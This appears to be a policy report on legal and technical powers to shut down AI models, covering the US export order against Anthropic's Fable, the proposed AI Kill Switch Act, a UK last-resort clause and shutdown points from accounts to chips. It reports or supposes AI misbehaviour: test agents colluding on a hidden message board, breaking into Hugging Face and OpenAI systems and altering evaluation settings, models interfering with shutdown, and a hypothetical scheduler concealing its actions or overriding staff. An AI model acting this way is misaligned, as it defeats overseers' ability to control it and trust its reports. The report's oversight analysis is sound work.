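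The regulation gives officials a plausible reason to act, since a foreign intelligence service would certainly want a model that finds software flaws. But it is a strange basis for cutting off users in Canada and Japan. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. A practical defence of banning nearly everyone outside the United States is that a Russian officer could open an account from Toronto, but that risk would justify strict customer checks at least as well.

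### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, export law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The 2018 Act therefore gave Commerce a way to apply export controls to foreign nationals using Fable in the United States, but only if using Fable counts as receiving technology.

Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit the law most easily because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so controlling the weights would barely affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might be the people needed to fix the flaw.

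The government might instead control particular answers. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working attack code might qualify, but a pumping schedule would not. Under this theory, Commerce would have to justify a complete ban by showing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that the letter restricted the models and did not mention specific outputs.

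The broadest and weakest theory is that export controls cover access to the running model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring some remote access under export controls, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

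Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But export rules already exclude the machine-readable version of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to the Harvard Law Review, there is little reason to treat a model's answers more strictly.

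The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models under export control, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that the administration should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that the Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect. Enforcing it would give the Commerce Department more control over copies of a model, but would not settle whether chatting with a model counts as an export.

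Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the general legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The sceptics have the better argument on access, because the order conflicts with what BIS had told companies for years.

### What stayed secret and who could review it

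Anthropic announced the order, but the government did not publish the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Officials did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and the technical assessments behind it were not public, so nobody outside the talks could tell exactly what had alarmed the officials.

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks whether other models have the same ability, what evidence Commerce used, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. It also asks whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the department adds an emerging technology to the control list. Ted Lieu, one of the four, introduced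 the AI Kill Switch Act in July.

The "is informed" procedure is fast partly because it leaves out officials who might object. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but "is informed" letters do not need their formal sign-off, and this one had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global's (2026) report on Kessler's testimony at a House hearing.

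Courts are also a weak check. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A judge therefore can't strike down such a decision simply because the agency ignored evidence or gave poor reasons.

A company can still argue that its constitutional rights were violated or that the agency acted "ultra vires", meaning outside its legal powers. Ultra vires arguments rarely succeed. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected one in a case about a Chinese textile mill, summarised in Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). A challenger must show, among other things, that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear statutory prohibition, so the agency's arguable misreading of the word "export" might not be enough.

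One Anthropic customer did sue. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to cancel the order. It dropped the suit after access returned, so no judge ruled on whether Commerce had the power it used. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty, and its dispute may also end before a court can resolve it.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

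Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to a US business.

The designation bars the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and bars contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon. It doesn't stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else. Governments normally use such powers to keep a suspect component out of their own equipment. A company that depends on defence work might still drop the supplier, because that is easier than proving none of its military projects uses a banned model.

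The government argued that a vendor's continuing control over its model is itself a security risk. Most customers of a hosted model can't stop its developer from changing what the model refuses to do, replacing it with a new version or suspending an account. When Fable returned in July, a single new classifier was enough to send some routine coding requests to a weaker model. A similar change could surprise a military unit during an operation.

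This is a serious argument, but it applies to every supplier of hosted AI, since OpenAI and Google can also change their models. To single out Anthropic, the government has to argue that it is more likely than other suppliers to use its control against a military customer. The government's main evidence is that Anthropic publicly refused certain uses, which makes it difficult to separate a judgement about security from punishment for the company's views.

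Courts have split over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the Pentagon still had a legal basis for excluding the company despite the California decision.

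The Pentagon's objection also creates a problem for any policy that relies on developers to shut models down. Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because it controlled every running copy of Fable. The Pentagon could reduce its dependence on a vendor by running its own copy of a model's weights on its own machines, but the developer could not then shut that copy down.

### Emergency, production and communications laws

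People sometimes suggest using other national-security laws to stop an AI service. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use it to stop Americans from dealing with a hostile foreign developer, or to bar a US company from serving people under sanctions. The Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

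The Act gives the government little power over an American model that schedules pumps for an American city, because the transaction involves no foreign interest. It also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, this exemption might protect a model and its answers, and the Act is an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put defence contracts ahead of other customers. The government might order a cloud company to reserve computing power for the military, which might slow the pump scheduler. The Act also lets the government collect information from industry, a power President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report on the training of their most powerful models. It gives no general power to switch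 off a product because it is dangerous. A president might try to use an allocation order to deprive a model of computing power, but this would stretch a law whose main purpose is to get things produced.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president can close facilities for "wire communication" or have the government take them over, with compensation to the owner. For radio, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. The power might let the government cut, for example, a water company's connection to an AI data centre. But Congress wrote the law for telegraph, telephone and radio, and it is doubtful that the data centre itself counts as a communications facility merely because people reach it over a network.

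### Orders and requests

Governments also ask companies to restrict AI without ordering them to. A request can be made by phone and needs no legal basis, defined scope or penalty for refusal. A company can dispute each of these in an order, but a company that agrees to a request has nothing obvious to challenge in court.

Several weeks before Fable's launch, officials had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and it quickly did so, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and described the limit as a short-term step.

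President Trump's executive order of 2 June takes a similar approach, setting up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Developers that remember what happened to Fable may therefore feel pressure to take part.

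In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Both companies had told the government that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

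An export-control letter could perhaps have barred the companies from sharing those findings with foreign nationals, including their own foreign researchers. It is much less clear that a letter could have stopped American employees from continuing the work in the United States. By asking the companies instead, the NSA could seek a broader restriction without having to show that any law allowed it.

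The companies appear to have done only part of this. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, says that they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause in the research.

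## Proposed emergency powers to shut down AI

Officials had to use an export law to take Fable offline in June 2026, although the law was poorly suited to the task. Legislators in Washington and London have each proposed emergency powers written for AI, but neither proposal has become law. The American bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a powerful model after one of several listed incidents. The British proposal would let a minister shut down AI systems and whole data centres.

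### Which companies and models the American bill covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the June order and to a July attack by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

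The U.S. House text of the bill covers any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. This applies regardless of what the developer actually paid, so a company can't avoid the threshold by owning its chips. The amount of computing needed to reach the threshold changes with cloud prices. If the price of renting a chip fell from $2 to $1 an hour, the threshold would rise from 50 million to 100 million chip-hours.

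A company must operate such a model, or a system that includes one, and supply the model to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together, the company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill wouldn't cover the water company, because the company doesn't supply the model to anyone else. A small software firm that sold the company its pump scheduler would also fall outside the bill, since its revenue would be far too low. An order would therefore go to the model's developer, or perhaps to a large cloud company that resells the model. If either shut the model down completely, many other customers would be affected.

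The revenue test also leaves a gap for new companies. A start-up that releases its first powerful model in February 2027 and earns $3 billion from it by December would not fall under the bill until January 2028.

The department could close that gap. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered models within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. In each update, it would weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that matters to national security, and the way developers release their weights. The initial dollar figures could therefore change, and a future secretary could cover many more companies without new legislation. Only companies that supply a model purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use have a fixed exemption.

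### What companies would have to be able to do

The department, acting through CISA, would also have 90 days to write rules on shutdown capability. Each covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, shut the model down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use.

Selective suspension could be the most useful of these in practice. Anthropic disconnected everybody in June, but a company that had prepared for narrower cutoffs might not have to. But the requirement would extend beyond catastrophes, since a company would have to be able to suspend any account that it or the department identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service.

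According to Lieu's office, the bill would establish a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown. However, the text would only direct the department to consider requiring companies to build such a system, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. The measures include slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The water company would benefit most from an earlier version, because the developer could return the scheduler to last month's behaviour without stopping the pumps, provided the old version had been kept ready to run.

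When it writes these rules, the department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't repeat that requirement for orders. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which is a different test from whether the shutdown would do more harm. A sensible official would consider the cities that depend on the model, but a court might have trouble requiring it.

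The bill doesn't require anyone to practise a shutdown, and CISA would check a company's compliance only after the company had received an order. The timing is also odd, because the binding rules are due after 90 days but CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down aren't due until after 180.

Lieu's office cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Support for making companies build that capability is separate from support for letting officials use it.

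### The incidents that would allow an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of the bill's four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred.

| Covered incident | How it might happen with the pump scheduler |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down | Staff disconnect the scheduler and it reconnects itself |
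| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Hospitals lose their water supply and patients die |
| The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | The scheduler reports full tanks while it drains them |
| Loss of control | The scheduler overrides staff instructions in order to save money |

Only the category of incident involving deaths or economic damage has a minimum size. Loss of control means the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and getting unauthorised access to the model's own weights. If the scheduler ran on a covered model, its behaviour would arguably meet this definition before anyone lost water.

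That is early enough to be useful, but the same definition covers trivial cases. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear to pass is pursuing a goal nobody intended, but that would not justify shutting down a model used by millions of people. The proportionality requirement should prevent such a shutdown, though the Secretary initially decides what is proportionate.

The list is much less useful against people who misuse a model that works as designed. If someone gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may not have hidden anything or resisted anyone, so the department might have to wait until ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million.

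### An order and its timetable

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn customers how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA could then inspect the company's systems. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

The company would have very little time to object. Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027.

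| Deadline | What happens | Maximum fines if the company has defied the order from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Noon on 3 March (48 hours) | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | $40 million |
| 8 March (five days after a petition made at the last moment) | Decision due; silence counts as refusal | $140 million |
| 30 April (60 days) | Last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review | $1.2 billion |

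The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. Going to court doesn't automatically pause it either, although the company could ask the judges to suspend it. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer before suing, so a well-prepared company would probably file in court on the first day.

Obeying a shutdown order could cost the smallest covered company, with $500 million in annual AI revenue, about $1.4 million a day, or nearly $10 million by 8 March. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could lose about $380 million in that week. The bill offers no compensation if the order is mistaken.

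The fines would hit smaller companies hardest. A fine of $20 million a day is almost 15 times the daily revenue of the company that takes in $500 million a year, but little more than a third of the daily revenue of the one that takes in $20 billion. The larger company could defy the order for 60 days, pay the maximum fine of $1.2 billion and still have about $2 billion of that period's revenue left. The department would also have to hold a hearing before it could fine anyone. Defiance would still be a serious risk, because the department could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for an injunction. Defying a judge is much more dangerous for executives than paying a daily fine.

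Other breaches of the bill, such as failing to maintain the required capability, carry fines of up to $2 million a day. But if a "technical defect" causes a breach and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the breach as never having happened. This clause could remove much of the pressure to comply. On a plain reading, it could excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, provided that the company fixed the mechanism within a month. Such a grace period makes sense for late paperwork but not for the shutdown mechanism, which the bill exists to guarantee.

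The bill also doesn't specify when an order ends. A developer that repaired its model on the tenth day would have missed the 48-hour window for reconsideration and would have to go to court or negotiate with officials, as Anthropic did in June.

### The British last-resort clause

The British proposal began as new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the rules that protect the networks behind essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the amendment with 11 co-sponsors, including two Conservatives. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the original text. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron later proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. The revised text is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

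Both versions would allow ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to direct a shutdown. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- A protected network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise.
- The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, which means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

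The catastrophe need not have happened yet, so a British minister could act while the tanks were draining across several cities, without having to count deaths or damage. The test also covers people who use AI as a weapon, because it applies whether or not the system acts autonomously.

But the test is too narrow in another way. It applies only if a network is compromised, so it wouldn't cover a model that helped somebody grow a dangerous pathogen in a private laboratory. Such a model could threaten more lives than a failed pumping station.

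The minister could shut down a data centre as well as an AI system. This would help if officials knew which building an attack was coming from but not which model inside was responsible, though it would also cut off every other customer in the building. The Lords version applies the narrower power to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to the operators of essential services, so it would probably cover the pump scheduler.

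The government's power over buildings depends on where they are. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them. If the scheduler runs in Virginia, a British minister can't send an inspector to turn off the electricity. A direction to the AI company might work if the company wants to keep its British customers. Kelly (2026) makes a related complaint in the headline of *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

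The British clause covers preparation in much more detail than the American bill. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The Lords version extends these duties to AI companies. Exercises could reveal problems that a written plan would not, such as a shutdown command that turns off the cooling before the computers. They would reveal more if customers such as the water company took part.

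A data centre couldn't restart until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent a repeat. The operator would have a clearer idea of what it must do to restart than under the American bill, though the regulations would still have to specify who decides whether the steps are good enough.

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Ministers would also have to publish a report every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including AI that could escape human oversight.

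The clause's right to apply to the High Court covers only a second set of powers, which ministers could use if they believed that an operator was breaking its preparation duties or was about to. Officials could then close premises or turn systems off themselves. They would have to give written notice and tell the operator of its right to apply to the court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. A company challenging the original shutdown direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

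The Lords version adds a penalty of up to two years in prison for breaking the preparation duties. It doesn't expressly make it an offence to refuse a shutdown order, although ministers could add this in regulations. The new penalty also changed the numbering, so the requirement to give written notice now refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on closing premises. This is easy to correct, but until then the notice requirement isn't properly linked to the power to close premises, which it is meant to restrain.

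### The attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026).

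Lieu's office lists this attack first among the reasons for the bill, but the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and developers would do less of it if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order.

OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. The department's reading is more sensible, especially for Hugging Face, which never agreed to be part of the test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled, so OpenAI would have a credible argument in court. Its argument would be stronger for 19 July, when the agents broke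 into OpenAI's own computers. Congress could settle most of this dispute by adding that the exclusion ends when a model reaches a system outside the test.

If the exclusion did not apply, the agents' behaviour would fit the definition of loss of control quite well. An order might still have come too late to stop the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, because the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident. If OpenAI had noticed the attack as it began and taken all 15 days, its report would have arrived more than 12 days after the attack ended. The department could then have stopped further tests with the same models, which might have been worthwhile, but it could not have protected Hugging Face unless it had learned of the attack another way.

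The British clause would have applied only if the attack had compromised a protected network, such as one belonging to an essential service in the UK.

### A jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Lieu's office also presents the bill as a replacement for the awkward use of export law against Fable. As currently worded, the bill wouldn't have worked in that case, because the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found hadn't led to a covered incident. The model did what its users asked, nobody died, and nobody reported any damage. The researchers' work might also have counted as structured testing.

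Some of the bill's supporters seem to think it goes further. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Those words resemble the section on what companies should be able to do, but the section on government orders requires that an incident "has occurred". If Congress wants to cover another case like Fable, it will have to let the department act on a credible risk. It would then need a stronger standard of evidence, because officials can nearly always describe a risk.

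The British clause could apply somewhat earlier. It doesn't define a compromise, but the bill's general definition includes anything that "enables" unauthorised access to a system. A jailbroken model that wrote a working attack on a British water company's network might meet that definition before anybody used the attack, though a demonstration on code that no essential service runs would not.

Another of Baroness Kidron's amendments would apply before release. Certain AI services would need approval from the UK's AI Security Institute before becoming available in the country, and would have to be shown to be incapable of evading shutdown, attacking critical infrastructure on their own, or committing several other dangerous acts. This would avoid the question of whether an emergency had begun, but the standard may be impossible to meet, because testing can't prove that a model has no dangerous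 abilities. The institute tested Fable before its launch, and researchers still found a jailbreak within two days.

### Models kept inside a company and models anyone can download

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Cost alone could make such a model a covered model under the American bill, but the bill applies only to companies that supply "such technology" to others and earn revenue from it. It does not specify whether "such technology" means the particular model or any covered model. A developer that sells an older covered model would have to be able to shut down its unreleased one only if the phrase means any covered model. A laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt under either reading, however powerful its systems.

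Whether a model has been released also matters for the July attack. California's complaint describes the models behind the attack as experimental, while Lieu's office names GPT-5.6 Sol. If the models were unreleased, OpenAI would have another objection to any order.

The two British versions treat internal models differently. NC12's definition of an emergency covers only AI systems that somebody has made available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so a purely internal model wouldn't qualify. The Lords version adds any AI system "operating from data centres". Under that version, a minister still couldn't order the shutdown of the internal model itself, but could shut down the British data centre that ran it.

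It is even harder to apply the American bill to open-weight models. A developer that only publishes weights for download doesn't run a hosted service and is unlikely to earn $500 million directly from the model. A developer that also sells access through its own website could fall under the bill, but it could stop only the copies on machines it controls. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting another developer's open model could also receive an order. When the department revises the definitions, it has to consider how developers release their weights, so it might extend the bill to more of these companies.

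The British power over data centres works better in this case because it doesn't depend on who made the model. A minister could stop copies running in large British facilities, but could not stop one on a server in the water company's pumping station unless officials had some power over the water company.

### Where the proposals stand

The American bill is still a proposal and will lapse if both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

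California lawmakers also tried to require developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but the governor vetoed their bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The state sued OpenAI in autumn 2026 over the July attack, but the lawsuit wouldn't give the state a general power to order shutdowns.

In the UK, the Commons debated NC12 on 16 June with many other amendments. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that it had support from MPs, but the government rejected it and the clause did not enter the bill. Its supporters tried again in the Lords' Grand Committee, where members can't hold votes and a single objection keeps an amendment out. Kelly reported that peers were still calling for an AI kill switch in early September.

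Meanwhile, government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister direct a provider of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product. The minister would have to consider that the product creates or could create a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The minister could act before any incident had happened, and the supplier could be anywhere in the world.

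With this power, a minister could order the water company to disconnect its pump scheduler, whether the model ran in Virginia or on a server in the pumping station. Other customers around the world would keep their service. In this respect, the power fits the pump case better than either shutdown proposal. But it covers national security, so an ordinary fault might not be enough to justify using it, and it can't stop the model from running elsewhere.

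The minister would normally have to consult the customer and the supplier and publish a notice of the direction. On national-security grounds, the minister could skip the consultation, withhold details or order the companies to keep quiet. Before any direction could be given, Parliament would have to approve regulations setting out which companies could receive one. In urgent cases, ministers could make the regulations before Parliament voted, but the regulations would expire after 28 days unless Parliament approved them.

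On 19 October the government put forward a further amendment on AI. It is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, appears to describe the same clause, calling it a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. The bill had by then reached its last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith objected that Parliament would have little more than a day to examine the clause. Much of the detail will come later in regulations that the government has promised to discuss with industry.

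## What can technically be switched off

A shutdown order takes effect only when somebody cancels a password, stops a program or cuts a power supply. Engineers can intervene at seven main points, from one user's account to the network. Narrow measures are quick and disturb few other people, but a determined user can often get round them. Broad measures are harder to evade, but they also stop a lot of unrelated work. The times below are rough estimates for a company that is prepared and willing to act.

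| Point | Who acts | How fast | What else stops | What it fails to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Developer | Seconds to minutes | Everyone who shares the account | The same person on a new account |
| Tool or permission | Owner of the connected system | Seconds to minutes | Other software that uses the same login | Actions already taken |
| Inference | Developer | Minutes to hours | Every customer of the model | Copies that other people hold |
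| Cloud customer | Cloud company | Minutes | Everything else the customer runs there | Machines the customer has elsewhere |
| Chips | Licensing body, if chips had such controls | Up to the length of a licence | Every program on those chips | Chips made without the controls |
| Data centre | Building operator | Minutes | Every tenant | Copies in other buildings |
| Network | Network operators | Minutes to days | Other traffic on the same route | Anything that runs locally |

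### Accounts and tools

Each request a business sends to a hosted model includes a key, a long password that identifies the customer. The developer's servers check the key before passing the request on, so new requests fail once the developer cancels the key, though answers already in progress may still arrive. A banned user can return with a new email address and payment card, or buy access through a reseller, so account bans work much better against a business such as a water company than against a criminal.

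Removing a tool is narrower still. The water company can disconnect the pump-scheduling agent by cancelling the login it uses for the pump controller. But the controller would keep following the last schedule it received, so if that schedule was draining the tanks, an engineer would have to replace it. An agent with broad permissions may also have created extra logins or set up small programs that run without it, and someone has to find those too.

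In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a model's shutdown mechanism should be kept where the model can't change it.

### Why a hosted model has no single switch

A popular model runs as many copies at once. The developer loads the weights onto groups of chips in several regions, often in buildings that belong to different cloud companies, and routing software sends each request to a group with spare capacity. If a building in Virginia loses power, requests go to Oregon or Ireland instead, and users may notice only a slower answer. Engineers build services this way so that no single failure can stop them, which also means that an official can't stop the model by closing one building.

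The developer can still stop all the copies, because they all depend on software that it controls. It can set the servers that receive requests to reject those for this model, and use the software that assigns work to the chips to unload the weights. Rejecting requests stops customers from using the model, but it doesn't stop agents that the developer is running on its own network, as OpenAI was in July 2026. Those agents stop only when engineers end the programs that run them.

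Some cloud companies also sell access to a developer's model through their own platforms, and the developer may need their help to cut off that access. Even so, Anthropic shut down Fable and Mythos within hours in June. The weights stayed in storage, so it could restore the models quickly once the government allowed it.

### Cutting off a cloud customer

A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that a business has downloaded and runs on its own or rented machines. This arrangement is common, and Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that even major US companies run Chinese models on their own servers to avoid sending sensitive data to an American AI company. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping these models spread.

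If the machines are rented, the cloud company can suspend the customer's account and shut the machines down within minutes. The suspension covers the whole account because cloud companies don't normally inspect the programs their customers run. A software firm that kept its payroll and a dangerous model on one account would lose both, but it could rent new machines from a competitor the same afternoon.

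Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, recommend strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work platforms to make it harder for an escaped AI system to acquire money and machines. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. The annual US defence bill, published on 8 December 2026, would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Cloud companies would then presumably have to check the identity of some of their foreign customers.

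### Licences built into chips

A chip with remote licensing would work only while it held a valid digital licence. A regulator or the manufacturer would sign each licence with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or fail to start. The regulator could shut down a data centre without the owner's cooperation by not renewing its chips' licences.

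With 30-day licences, a dangerous system might run for another month. One-hour licences would expire soon enough to be useful, but every data centre would then depend on the licensing service, and a failure there lasting more than an hour could stop them all, including those that serve hospitals and water companies. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue false licences, and owners could keep using older chips that lack the control.

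In 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill that would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. Tracking has advanced much further in Congress than blocking startup. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based restrictions on chip use their lowest readiness grade, reserved for ideas without a working prototype.

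### Checking where chips are

Location checks are closer to use. In the most promising design, trusted servers around the world send a signal to a chip and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a reply four milliseconds after sending its signal, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres of fibre away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Satellite positioning would be less reliable, because smugglers can fake the signals and data-centre walls often block them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

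The server also has to know that the right chip replied. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a smuggler with physical access might extract the key and put it in a computer in Singapore while using the chip itself in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* suggests recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

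In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough assessment so far. It concludes that timed signals would produce useful leads on smuggling at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that their shortcomings have received too little attention. The researchers compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software. One researcher told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timed signals and physical inspections were secure and accurate enough. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

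*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, was more optimistic. It estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A location check can't shut down a chip, but it can help officials find data centres they wouldn't otherwise know to close. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An American shutdown order would have little effect on a model running on those chips.

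### What US chip legislation requires

No US law yet requires either kind of control, though that may change soon. The House's final version of the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips that shows whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The department could choose timed signals or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. An amendment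 to the defence bill that Huizenga (2026) proposed in June would also have the department look for ways to detect illegal access to chips.

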